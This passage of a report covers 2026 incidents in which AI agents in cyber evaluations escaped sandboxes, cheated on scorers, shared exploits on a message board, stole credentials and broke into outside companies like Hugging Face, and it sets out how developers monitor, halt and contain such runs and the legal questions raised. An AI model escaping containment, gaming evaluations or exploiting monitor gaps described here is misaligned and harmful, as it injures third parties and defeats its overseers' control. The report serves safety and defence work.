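Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it had to judge the model partly from other benchmark results and the general trend.

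These corrections also assume that the evaluator can identify the contaminated runs. AISI has people review the transcripts of every capability evaluation to keep cheating out of its published results. It says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in these evaluations. But the review is slow, and AISI worries that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes the same risk. The centre has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, which could show whether earlier scores need correcting.

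When agents share information, they can distort the overall score as well as individual runs. If one agent finds an exploit and 20 others copy it, the evaluator may record 21 successes for a single discovery. Sharing can also lower a score. Some of the July agents risked their own tasks in experiments meant to help the others, and an agent that crashes its target this way will fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. Removing suspicious passes would leave those failures in the result.

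A low corrected score can still give a false sense of safety. An agent that fails its assigned exploit but breaks into a production system while trying has shown a dangerous ability that the score leaves out. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack required no jump beyond what was already known about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may not have changed the estimate of their abilities much. But an evaluator should report such a break-in next to the score, along with the computing time and help from other agents that it took, because both affect how much can be inferred about what a single agent can do.

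## Detecting and stopping a run that has gone out of bounds

An evaluator can report a break-in next to a score only if it knows the break-in happened. It can find out by monitoring the run as the agent works or by reviewing the records later. If a monitor catches the Pixelmill agent attacking the maintainers' website, someone can stop the run before the site crashes. Reviewing the transcript a month later would be too late to prevent the crash, though the reviewer could still explain it to the maintainers.

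Reviewing past runs can still prevent later incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising anything outside them. It then began repairing the sandboxes.

### What each kind of record shows

Network records list which machines exchanged data, when and how much. They are easy to interpret in a sealed sandbox, where any connection to the outside means something is wrong, but much harder when the agent is allowed online. AISI's agents were supposed to download tools, so outgoing traffic was normal, and the security team noticed a problem only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

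Host-machine sensors record events on a computer, such as a process gaining administrator rights. They can reveal an agent taking over the machine running its sandbox, even if the agent sends nothing over the network. But they cover only the machines they run on, so OpenAI's sensors couldn't show what its agents were doing inside the application on Modal.

The harness can check each tool call, or command from the model, before running it, which makes tool calls the natural place to block an action. However, a single command can start a program that keeps working on its own. The script that OpenAI's agents installed on Hugging Face's servers fetched new instructions every five seconds, so checking the command that installed it wouldn't reveal everything the script did afterwards.

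The model's written reasoning can show why the model ran a command and what it plans to do next, so this reasoning may give the earliest warning. But monitors that read it can miss cases, as Anthropic found when it tested some of these monitors on its own incidents.

OpenAI now combines several of these records. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Another AI model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person.

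The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, so it has only a 1 in 20 chance of seeing any single harmful action they miss. If an agent takes 60 such actions and the selections are independent, the chance that the reviewing model sees at least one rises to 95% (1 − 0.95^60), though it still has to recognise the harm.

### How long detection and stopping took

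| Case in 2026 | Activity began | Alert or discovery | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first takeover of Artifactory | June 26 | June 27 | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| OpenAI, internet access after the rebuild | July 8 | July 19 | From July 19, 5.5 hours after the alert |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | Within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | July 23–24 | Already over |
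| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Already over |
| OpenAI, training run with the DNS flaw | September | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours later |

OpenAI's June case shows that early detection isn't enough to stop a run. A security tool detected agents scanning the research network for open services. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. Another internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26.

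The next alert came on July 5, after Artifactory failed. This time responders recognised that agents had taken control of the service. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that a message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

On July 19, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's access rights came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's cluster, including reading the 956 stored secrets.

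OpenAI linked its own incident to the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the newly disclosed break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted the company again about Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already revoked the credentials because of the attack. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents regained internet access and 23 days since the June 27 alert.

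In AISI's incident, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code it had submitted to a real project. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines, but by then agents had been acting outside the scope for three days. AISI attributes part of the delay in detecting this to relying on general security monitoring instead of a system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

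Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, not because of an alert, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a reviewer checks a random tenth of the runs, any bad run has a 90% chance of going unread.

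### Anthropic's search of its old runs

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six affected runs, four of them attacks on the same website. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included the January incident, which brought the total to seven affected runs.

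Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run a search this large.

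Such a search also depends on intact records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing transcripts so that each record can be written once and never changed. This protects them from tampering by agents and accidental edits by staff.

### What a clean search can prove

Suppose an evaluator screens 100,000 runs with a method that catches half of all cases, and finds none. If a fraction *p* of runs are bad, the chance that any given run is both bad and caught is 0.5*p*. The chance of finding nothing is then:

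(1 − 0.5*p*)^100,000

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding no cases falls to 5%. This occurs when 0.5*p* × 100,000 is about 3, so *p* is about 6 per 100,000. If the true rate were higher, the search would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. The bound would be 3 per 100,000 if the search caught every case, and 30 per 100,000 if it caught a tenth of them.

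Even a rate of 6 bad runs per 100,000 isn't negligible for an evaluator that runs many tests, because its next 10,000 runs would have a 45% chance of including at least one.

The catch rate is the hardest number to establish. In a two-stage search, both stages have to flag a case, so if each stage catches 70% of the cases it receives, the whole search catches only 49%. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time (0.47^4), so this result doesn't rule out a method that misses half. An evaluator could learn more by planting many realistic test cases in the records and counting how many the search finds.

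The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. If the method can't recognise a category of misconduct, searching more transcripts won't reveal it. Dividing the number of incidents by 481 million wouldn't give a useful rate, because that total includes much work other than cyber-capability evaluations.

### Why Anthropic's and AISI's rates can't be compared

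Anthropic's July review found about 4 affected runs per 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. Very little of this gap can be attributed to differences in how safely the two organisations test.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope, including failed attempts. AISI's figure would probably have been lower under Anthropic's standard.

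AISI also gave all its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model could have obtained it, whether or not it did. AISI's runs all came from a single evaluation with some faulty prompts, and more than a third of them used Mythos 5, which took nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

AISI's experts could examine 122 runs far more closely than anyone could examine 141,006, so Anthropic may have missed a larger share of its cases. A fair comparison of the two organisations would require the same models, tasks and access, with one definition of a case applied to all the transcripts.

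### Blocking, paging and halting

Anthropic now runs a live classifier on its internal cyber evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing similar monitoring.

A blocking system in a cyber-capability evaluation has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. OpenAI's production filters would have flagged the July runs, but also the assigned ExploitGym work. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked Anthropic's first three incidents, but that finding is limited by the same problem. Anthropic's new live monitors are more relevant because they target attempts to leave the environment, and Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

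Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. For Pixelmill, a simple rule that allows connections only to the target would catch an attack on the maintainers' website, whether or not the traffic looked malicious. After a false alarm, the evaluator usually only has to repeat the run. But if the monitor often stops legitimate exploits, the model's score will be too low, so someone should check the stopped runs before counting them as failures.

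OpenAI relies more on paging staff. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

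Up to an hour could therefore pass between a serious concern and a pause, which is too slow to prevent some harms. On July 11, agents posted stolen credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after secrets first leaked from a Hugging Face server. Still, an hour is short compared with the days the whole attack lasted.

During the September training run, this system's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert counted as a critical violation, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin.

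In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identifier, which the servers running the model check with Control Room before producing output. Once someone cancels the job, the servers refuse its requests. If Control Room fails, they refuse every request. OpenAI put the check in the servers because researchers constantly change the code of individual experiments, and a fault in that code could disable a stop command.

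OpenAI says the model can make no further progress once 35 seconds have passed since Control Room received the instruction. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* attributes the delay to temporary storage of earlier authorisations, which helps the system handle the volume of requests. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September, almost all the delay came before anyone gave the order, so a faster halt would have saved little time. Letting the monitor order a stop by itself, as Diario TI reports it now can in serious cases, could save much more.

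Cutting off the model also doesn't stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running without new model output. In a cyber-capability evaluation, that could include an exploit already in progress, so the evaluator needs to freeze the sandbox and cut its network connection too. Neither measure could reach the script on Hugging Face's servers, which only Hugging Face could remove. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published how often it halts jobs or how many halts follow false alarms.

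### Would OpenAI have had more than a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team before its agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this in October by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach.

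The length of the warning depends on what counts as the escape. If it was when the agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, at 00:06 UTC on July 8, the alert would have come at about 00:36. But if the breach began when a Hugging Face server first returned its secrets, an alert as late as 22:38 on July 9 would still fit the claim of 30 hours. Agents first took over the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes on July 9.

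| Step in the attack (UTC) | If the alert came at 00:36 on July 8 | If the alert came at 22:38 on July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run code in the Modal application, July 9, 08:30 | 32 hours' warning | Alert 14 hours too late |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face credentials, July 10, 09:41 | 57 hours' warning | 11 hours' warning |
| Hugging Face server returns its secrets, July 11, 04:38 | 76 hours' warning | 30 hours' warning |
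| Agents run a command on a Hugging Face server, July 11, 16:07 | 88 hours' warning | 41 hours' warning |

OpenAI's claim is therefore consistent with its own timeline for Hugging Face's servers, but the same warning might have come too late for the application on Modal. Thirty hours should have been enough to protect Hugging Face, even with responses as slow as those on July 19 and in September. But staff would have had to stop the whole evaluation and close the route through Artifactory, because other agents could have continued using the methods and credentials on the message board.

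The replay is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI carried it out itself after studying the incident, and nobody has published an independent check. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blames "a total lack of oversight" and writes that OpenAI simply didn't look. This is partly right, since OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in the July cyber evaluations. But its security tool had raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and responders had correctly identified the message board and the misuse of Artifactory. OpenAI already had far more than a day's warning. Its August rule, under which staff must pause a run if they can't dismiss a serious alert, could have made more difference than another alert.

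## The controls an exploit-finding evaluation needs

Pausing a run limits the damage after an agent has gone out of bounds, but evaluators would rather keep it in bounds. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the Australian government each published controls for this purpose. Most are ordinary security measures, such as cutting network connections and limiting what a login can do. Several would probably have prevented incidents from earlier in the year. The four organisations differ on when an agent may go online, who should test the sandbox and which evaluations need the controls.

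### Which requirements are binding

None of these requirements is legally binding. Anthropic's rules of August 31 come closest to binding outsiders. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and resumed outside cyber evaluations with them in place. An evaluator that refused would presumably lose access. Anthropic says it follows the same rules, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks that others do.

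The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident covers only OpenAI's own research systems. The report lists most of the plan under "Changes made", although some items were not yet in place. OpenAI had required microVMs in the affected research environment since July, but was still developing automated security tests and a tool for halting evaluations across the company. OpenAI's research infrastructure now includes the halting tool, called Control Room. Raj reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe. In November, OpenAI described a further safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

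The AI Security Institute (AISI) had promised to make three changes before resuming its riskiest evaluations: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI reports that all three are in place and that most evaluation work can resume. It calls this a first phase. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers but hopes that shared best practice could later inform formal standards.

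The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. The guidance recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### The controls and the failures they address

| Purpose | Requirement | Status | Failure in 2026 | Would it probably have prevented the failure? |
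|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Run high-risk code only in sandboxes based on virtual machines (OpenAI) | In place at OpenAI | Agents took over the machine beneath their sandbox on July 9 | Perhaps, but agents had already reached the internet another way |
| Network | No internet by default, and no outside connection except to the model (Anthropic) | Commitment asked of evaluators | Claude models attacked real companies, and AISI's agents targeted real developers | Yes, in both cases |
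| Supporting services | Isolate, restrict or replace services the sandbox can reach (OpenAI) | Partly in place | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Yes, if OpenAI had removed the service, but restricting it had already failed once |
| Credentials | Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials (*Securing AI testing environments*) | Guidance | Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in its task | Yes, if the credentials hadn't worked outside the task |
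| Stored answers | No separate requirement in OpenAI's plan or Anthropic's rules | None | Agents searched Hugging Face for solutions and for ways to fool the scorer | Keeping the evaluator's answers offline probably wouldn't have been enough |
| Task design | Confirm that tasks are solvable, and state the scope as instructions (Anthropic) | Commitment asked of evaluators | Agents stuck on unsolved tasks filled the July message board | It would have made the failure less likely |
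| Checks before a run | Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model look for flaws (Anthropic) | Commitment asked of evaluators | Irregular's environment was online when its prompts said it was offline | Yes, for the direct connection |
| Recovery | Decide who may approve a restart (OpenAI), and test emergency shutdown (*Securing AI testing environments*) | Promised; guidance | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents got out the next day | Only if approval had required a demanding test of the repair |

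The network controls would have prevented the most incidents, and switching off a connection takes almost no effort. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer, the environment's configuration, so one mistake was enough to put a model online.

The agents' containers in the July incident at OpenAI already lacked direct internet access, so OpenAI's plan also bars high-risk work from transitive internet access, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and another around the cluster. The plan also aims to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Agents did something similar on July 19, when they used stolen credentials to create public entry points to OpenAI's research infrastructure.

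Short-lived credentials help only if the agent can't get replacements, so the evaluator also has to keep the system that issues credentials out of the agent's reach. On July 9, agents got Artifactory to issue them access tokens that were valid for a year. A one-hour limit would have made each token less useful, but the agents might have requested more. The signing key they stole four days later would have made any time limit pointless.

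A separate rule for stored answers is missing. Cutting off the internet keeps the agent from reaching other people's copies of the answers, but the evaluator's own answers and grading program may still be on a machine the agent can attack.

OpenAI's recovery after the July 19 alert went much further than its rebuild of Artifactory two weeks earlier. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether it can restart and under what restrictions.

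Evaluators also need to know which earlier runs a fault affected. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network rules in force, the targets and the safeguards. With such records, Anthropic might have found its January incident in its first search. The record has to come from measuring the network, because a copy of the intended settings would have listed Irregular's environment as offline.

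### How evaluators test containment

Anthropic wants evaluators to have the model under test attack its own sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. Staff then tell it to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise it closely, give it no internet access, and ideally place a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length, because an evaluation may give the model thousands of chances to escape.

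In the Pixelmill example, the model might find from the configuration that the package proxy can connect to any internet address. The evaluator could then remove the proxy before any agent attacked it. If the model breaks out, the evaluator should rebuild the sandbox and delete whatever the model wrote. Otherwise a leftover tool or note could help later runs escape, as the agents' notes on Artifactory did.

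OpenAI tests on a much larger scale. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the tests OpenAI announced in October used hundreds of billions of tokens, at least 2,000 times the token budget for one attempt in the newer SandboxEscapeBench results. In response to the escapes, OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and other open-source projects, which also benefit evaluators who could not run a test this large.

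The two companies' procedures also differ in which model attacks the sandbox. Anthropic's rules call for the model under test, which is the agent the sandbox must hold. OpenAI uses its strongest models, which gives a safety margin whenever the model under test is weaker. A second model also helps if the one under test holds back, as GPT-5.2 did when it asked for proof of authorisation instead of trying to escape. An evaluator would ideally use both, but an outside body testing a new frontier model may have no stronger model available.

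Passing such a test shows only that the attempts made in it failed. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory failed, but agents got through about 35 hours later. Nobody had planned them as a test, but the three attempts would have been a very weak one, because even if each had a 63% chance of success, all three would fail about 5% of the time (0.37³).

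Even a much longer test is weak evidence that a large evaluation will have no escapes. If a model makes 300 supervised attempts and never escapes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of escape is about 1% per attempt, by the same calculation as for a clean search of old runs. If ordinary runs had a 1% chance of escape, an evaluation with 1,000 runs would almost certainly include one. To be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in those 1,000 runs is at most 5%, the evaluator would need about 58,000 clean attempts.

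That number is probably too high in practice, because an agent told to escape tries much harder than one told to exploit Pixelmill. However, copies of the same model may all miss the same flaw, and the July agents got further by sharing what they found. Testing is most useful when it finds a flaw to repair, and a clean result doesn't justify removing a second layer of containment.

Results also go out of date. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap. It is adding automated probes that repeatedly check the controls, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Anthropic's requirement to verify the configuration before every evaluation addresses the same problem with less effort.

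A containment test can also miss a danger that the testers don't regard as a fault. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations (*Updates on AISI's work*). Less than three weeks later, AISI's agents used internet access to target real people. Staff had granted that access on purpose, so it wasn't a misconfiguration for the search to find.

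In an earlier AISI experiment, published in April, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. An agent that knows who is testing it may know better where to look for answers, so evaluators should also record what a model can learn without escaping.

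### Matching the controls to the model and the task

Applying every control to every test would waste money. OpenAI's plan sets a baseline for all its research and adds protections for high-risk work. In a November post, OpenAI explained that it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Two hypothetical evaluations show how much the controls can differ.

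In one example, a university lecturer gives 30 beginner CTF puzzles to a small model with downloadable weights, which has so far solved only the easiest puzzles of this kind. The puzzles run in a virtual machine without a network card, on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable. The model runs on the same computer, outside the virtual machine, so the computer can stay disconnected from the network. The lecturer keeps the solutions elsewhere, confirms that each puzzle works, checks the virtual machine's isolation by trying to reach an outside address from it, and starts each puzzle from a fresh copy. Reading the logs afterwards is enough, and nobody needs to be on call.

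The virtual machine is still worth having, because even the weaker models in SandboxEscapeBench sometimes broke out of badly configured containers, and a lecturer in a hurry could easily leave a similar weakness by accident.

In the other evaluation, a developer asks its newest unreleased model to find zero-days in the current version of Pixelmill, over 2,000 runs with the safeguards off. This evaluation needs every control in the table. The runs should have their own hardware, with no live package proxy and no credentials that work anywhere else. Before the runs, the developer's strongest models should spend days attacking the setup, and staff need to practise shutting everything down. During the runs, a monitor needs to be able to stop an agent without human approval.

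The developer must also protect the results. Many people use the current version of Pixelmill, so a log containing a working exploit is dangerous even if the agent never leaves its sandbox. Only a few people should be able to read these logs until Pixelmill's maintainers have fixed the flaw. The lecturer doesn't have this problem, because the flaws in the CTF puzzles exist nowhere else.

Anthropic's rule that a task must be solvable in principle is hard to apply here because nobody knows whether Pixelmill contains an undiscovered flaw. The developer can instead accept "no flaw found" as an answer, and plant flaws in some copies of the program to check whether the model stops searching too early.

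Isolation should depend mainly on what the model can do, while the danger of the task determines how carefully the evaluator must guard the results. If the lecturer replaced the small model with the developer's, the puzzles would be just as easy, but the containment would no longer be adequate. The agent that first probed Artifactory in May was only trying to complete a spreadsheet. A new model, a bigger token budget or an extra tool should prompt a new assessment.

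The published documents differ in which tests they cover. Anthropic's rules cover outside tests of its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so they wouldn't apply to the lecturer. The Australian guidance covers cyber testing in which an agent can run code or use tools, including the beginner puzzles. The wider definition is safer because no developer controls access to models with downloadable weights. But it would be excessive if it led a cautious university to demand the full set of controls for a classroom exercise.

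### Cost, realism and who gets to test

Full containment is beyond most universities and small companies. AISI spent about two months strengthening its security, using several of its own teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre, before it resumed most of its work. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, mostly before the July disclosures, although that effort covered the whole company. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that sandboxing is harder than the public assumes but still tractable.

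The cost objection has little force for weak models, because the lecturer's precautions take an afternoon. AISI also provides a free sandboxing toolkit and parts of its own evaluation software. The objection is much stronger for academics who study frontier models with the safeguards off, as ExploitGym did. Lowering the standard for them would shift the risk to outsiders who have no say. Public funders could instead pay for a shared, well-isolated facility where researchers can bring their tasks.

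Strict isolation also makes tests somewhat less realistic, and the organisations differ on how much realism to give up. Anthropic allows exceptions to its no-internet rule if it and the evaluator conclude that they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. OpenAI's plan limits high-risk work to a cached internet service, but allows other research to get live pages through that service case by case. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a middle course in which tests move from simulated networks to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Evaluators would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval.

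Raising access in stages is sensible if evaluators can learn something at each stage that they couldn't learn at the previous one. Live access shouldn't automatically be the final stage for the strongest models, because the case for it weakens as models improve. Anthropic's exception also depends on monitors that stop an agent in time, and they can't undo a request that has already reached a stranger's server.

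High security standards may also concentrate testing in a few bodies that depend on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. A British minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but under voluntary agreements.

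Anthropic's rules add to this dependence because the company decides which evaluators are secure enough to test its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between developers and outside evaluators, with possible conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Even a developer acting in good faith may find it easier to trust the security of an evaluator it already likes.

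Giving more outside evaluators access to models has its own risks, because each evaluator is another place where a model could escape or someone could steal it. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that RUSI, a British defence think tank, found the security of this access poorly mapped and inadequately standardised. Relying on a few evaluators is also risky, because one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers at once, as Irregular's faulty scenario did.

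A common standard, checked by someone other than the developer, would let small evaluators prove that they are secure enough, but no accepted standard exists yet. TechRadar describes a draft scheme that scores seven layers of a sandbox on how firmly the system enforces each restriction. The layers include the network boundary and the handling of credentials. A restriction that the kernel enforces irreversibly gets 3 out of 4, although an agent with a suitable kernel exploit might still defeat it. Such scores would help people compare designs, but an evaluator planning to test a frontier model would also need to have strong agents attack the finished system.

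## Authorisation, notice and responsibility

Even an evaluator with an excellent sandbox needs permission to attack the systems inside it. In ordinary penetration testing, a company hires specialists to break into its systems and gives them that permission in writing. The SC Media commentary on testing contracts lists the usual terms: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials the testers may use, when they must stop, and a duty to notify the company if they find production data. The permission covers only what the company controls, so a company that rents its servers can't authorise an attack on the hosting provider's network or on another customer's data.

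### Whose consent is missing

Suppose the Pixelmill evaluator tests a developer's model on a machine rented from a hosting provider. The evaluator can authorise attacks on its own copy of Pixelmill. The developer can permit the use of its model but can't authorise attacks on other people's systems. If the agent breaks out of its container onto the host machine, it does so without the provider's consent. If it then reads another customer's files, it also lacks that customer's consent, which the provider can't normally give on the customer's behalf.

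| Crossing in 2026 | Permission that existed | Permission that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over Artifactory | OpenAI's, to install packages | OpenAI's, to take control of the service |
| They took over an application on Modal | The application's owner accepted submissions from anyone | The owner's, to take control of the container |
| They broke into Hugging Face | Ordinary use of public pages and datasets | Hugging Face's, and that of users whose private files and credentials they took |
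| Claude attacked a real website | Irregular's, to attack a fictional company | The website owner's |
| AISI's agents targeted a software project | AISI's, to use the internet | The maintainer's |

The Modal case is the least clear, because the owner of a CyberGym grader arguably invites some exploitation. But inviting people to crash a program doesn't give them permission to take over the container around it. Similarly, leaving a password in a public dataset is careless, but it doesn't authorise anyone to use the password.

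The big providers' policies have followed the same principle. In 2025, Amazon Web Services let customers test their own resources on a list of its services without asking first, and Google Cloud allowed tests that affected only the customer's own projects. GitHub let people publish exploit code for research but not use the site to deliver attacks or control compromised machines. These rules suit human testers, who can stop where their client's resources end. An evaluator whose agent breaks out may breach them even though no employee decided to attack anything. The evaluator should therefore tell the provider about the test in advance and agree in writing what the agent may attack and whom to call if it goes further.

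### Computer-misuse law and intent

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. People who suffer enough loss can also sue under the Act. It is not settled how the Act applies when nobody directed the attack. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026) that no court had yet decided how to measure intent in such a case. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) considered it too early to say whether anyone had broken the law.

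Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case against a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They rely on a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. But recklessness is enough only for the damage; the access itself must be intentional, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

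Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) is more doubtful about criminal liability, because it considers intent much harder to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that analysis. Courts also recognise wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of facts that would show wrongdoing. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, and its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and an alert in June. Those facts make it hard to call another escape unforeseeable, though foreseeing an escape is different from knowing that agents would break into another company.

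Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act, and how its case differed from that of the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the worm's author, Robert Morris, although the worm had spread without further direction from him. One difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from them.

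The closest recent ruling came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent used Amazon's website to shop for customers. On August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the court also held that an AI agent isn't a person under the CFAA, so the agent itself can't have the necessary intent.

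If responsibility follows the user, a developer running its own evaluation looks more exposed to liability than one selling an agent, because it is both developer and user. But Perplexity's customers had sent their agent to Amazon, whereas nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. In a test like Irregular's, it is unclear whether the user is the evaluator or the developer. The ruling may settle none of this, since Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* notes that the court kept it narrow and said it did not apply to other facts.

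In the UK, the basic offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no such intent in OpenAI's case and suggests that the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can do serious harm. Section 3 does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. AISI's staff meant to give their agents internet access, but that doesn't mean they intended an attack on a stranger's project.

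### Negligence, strict liability and contract

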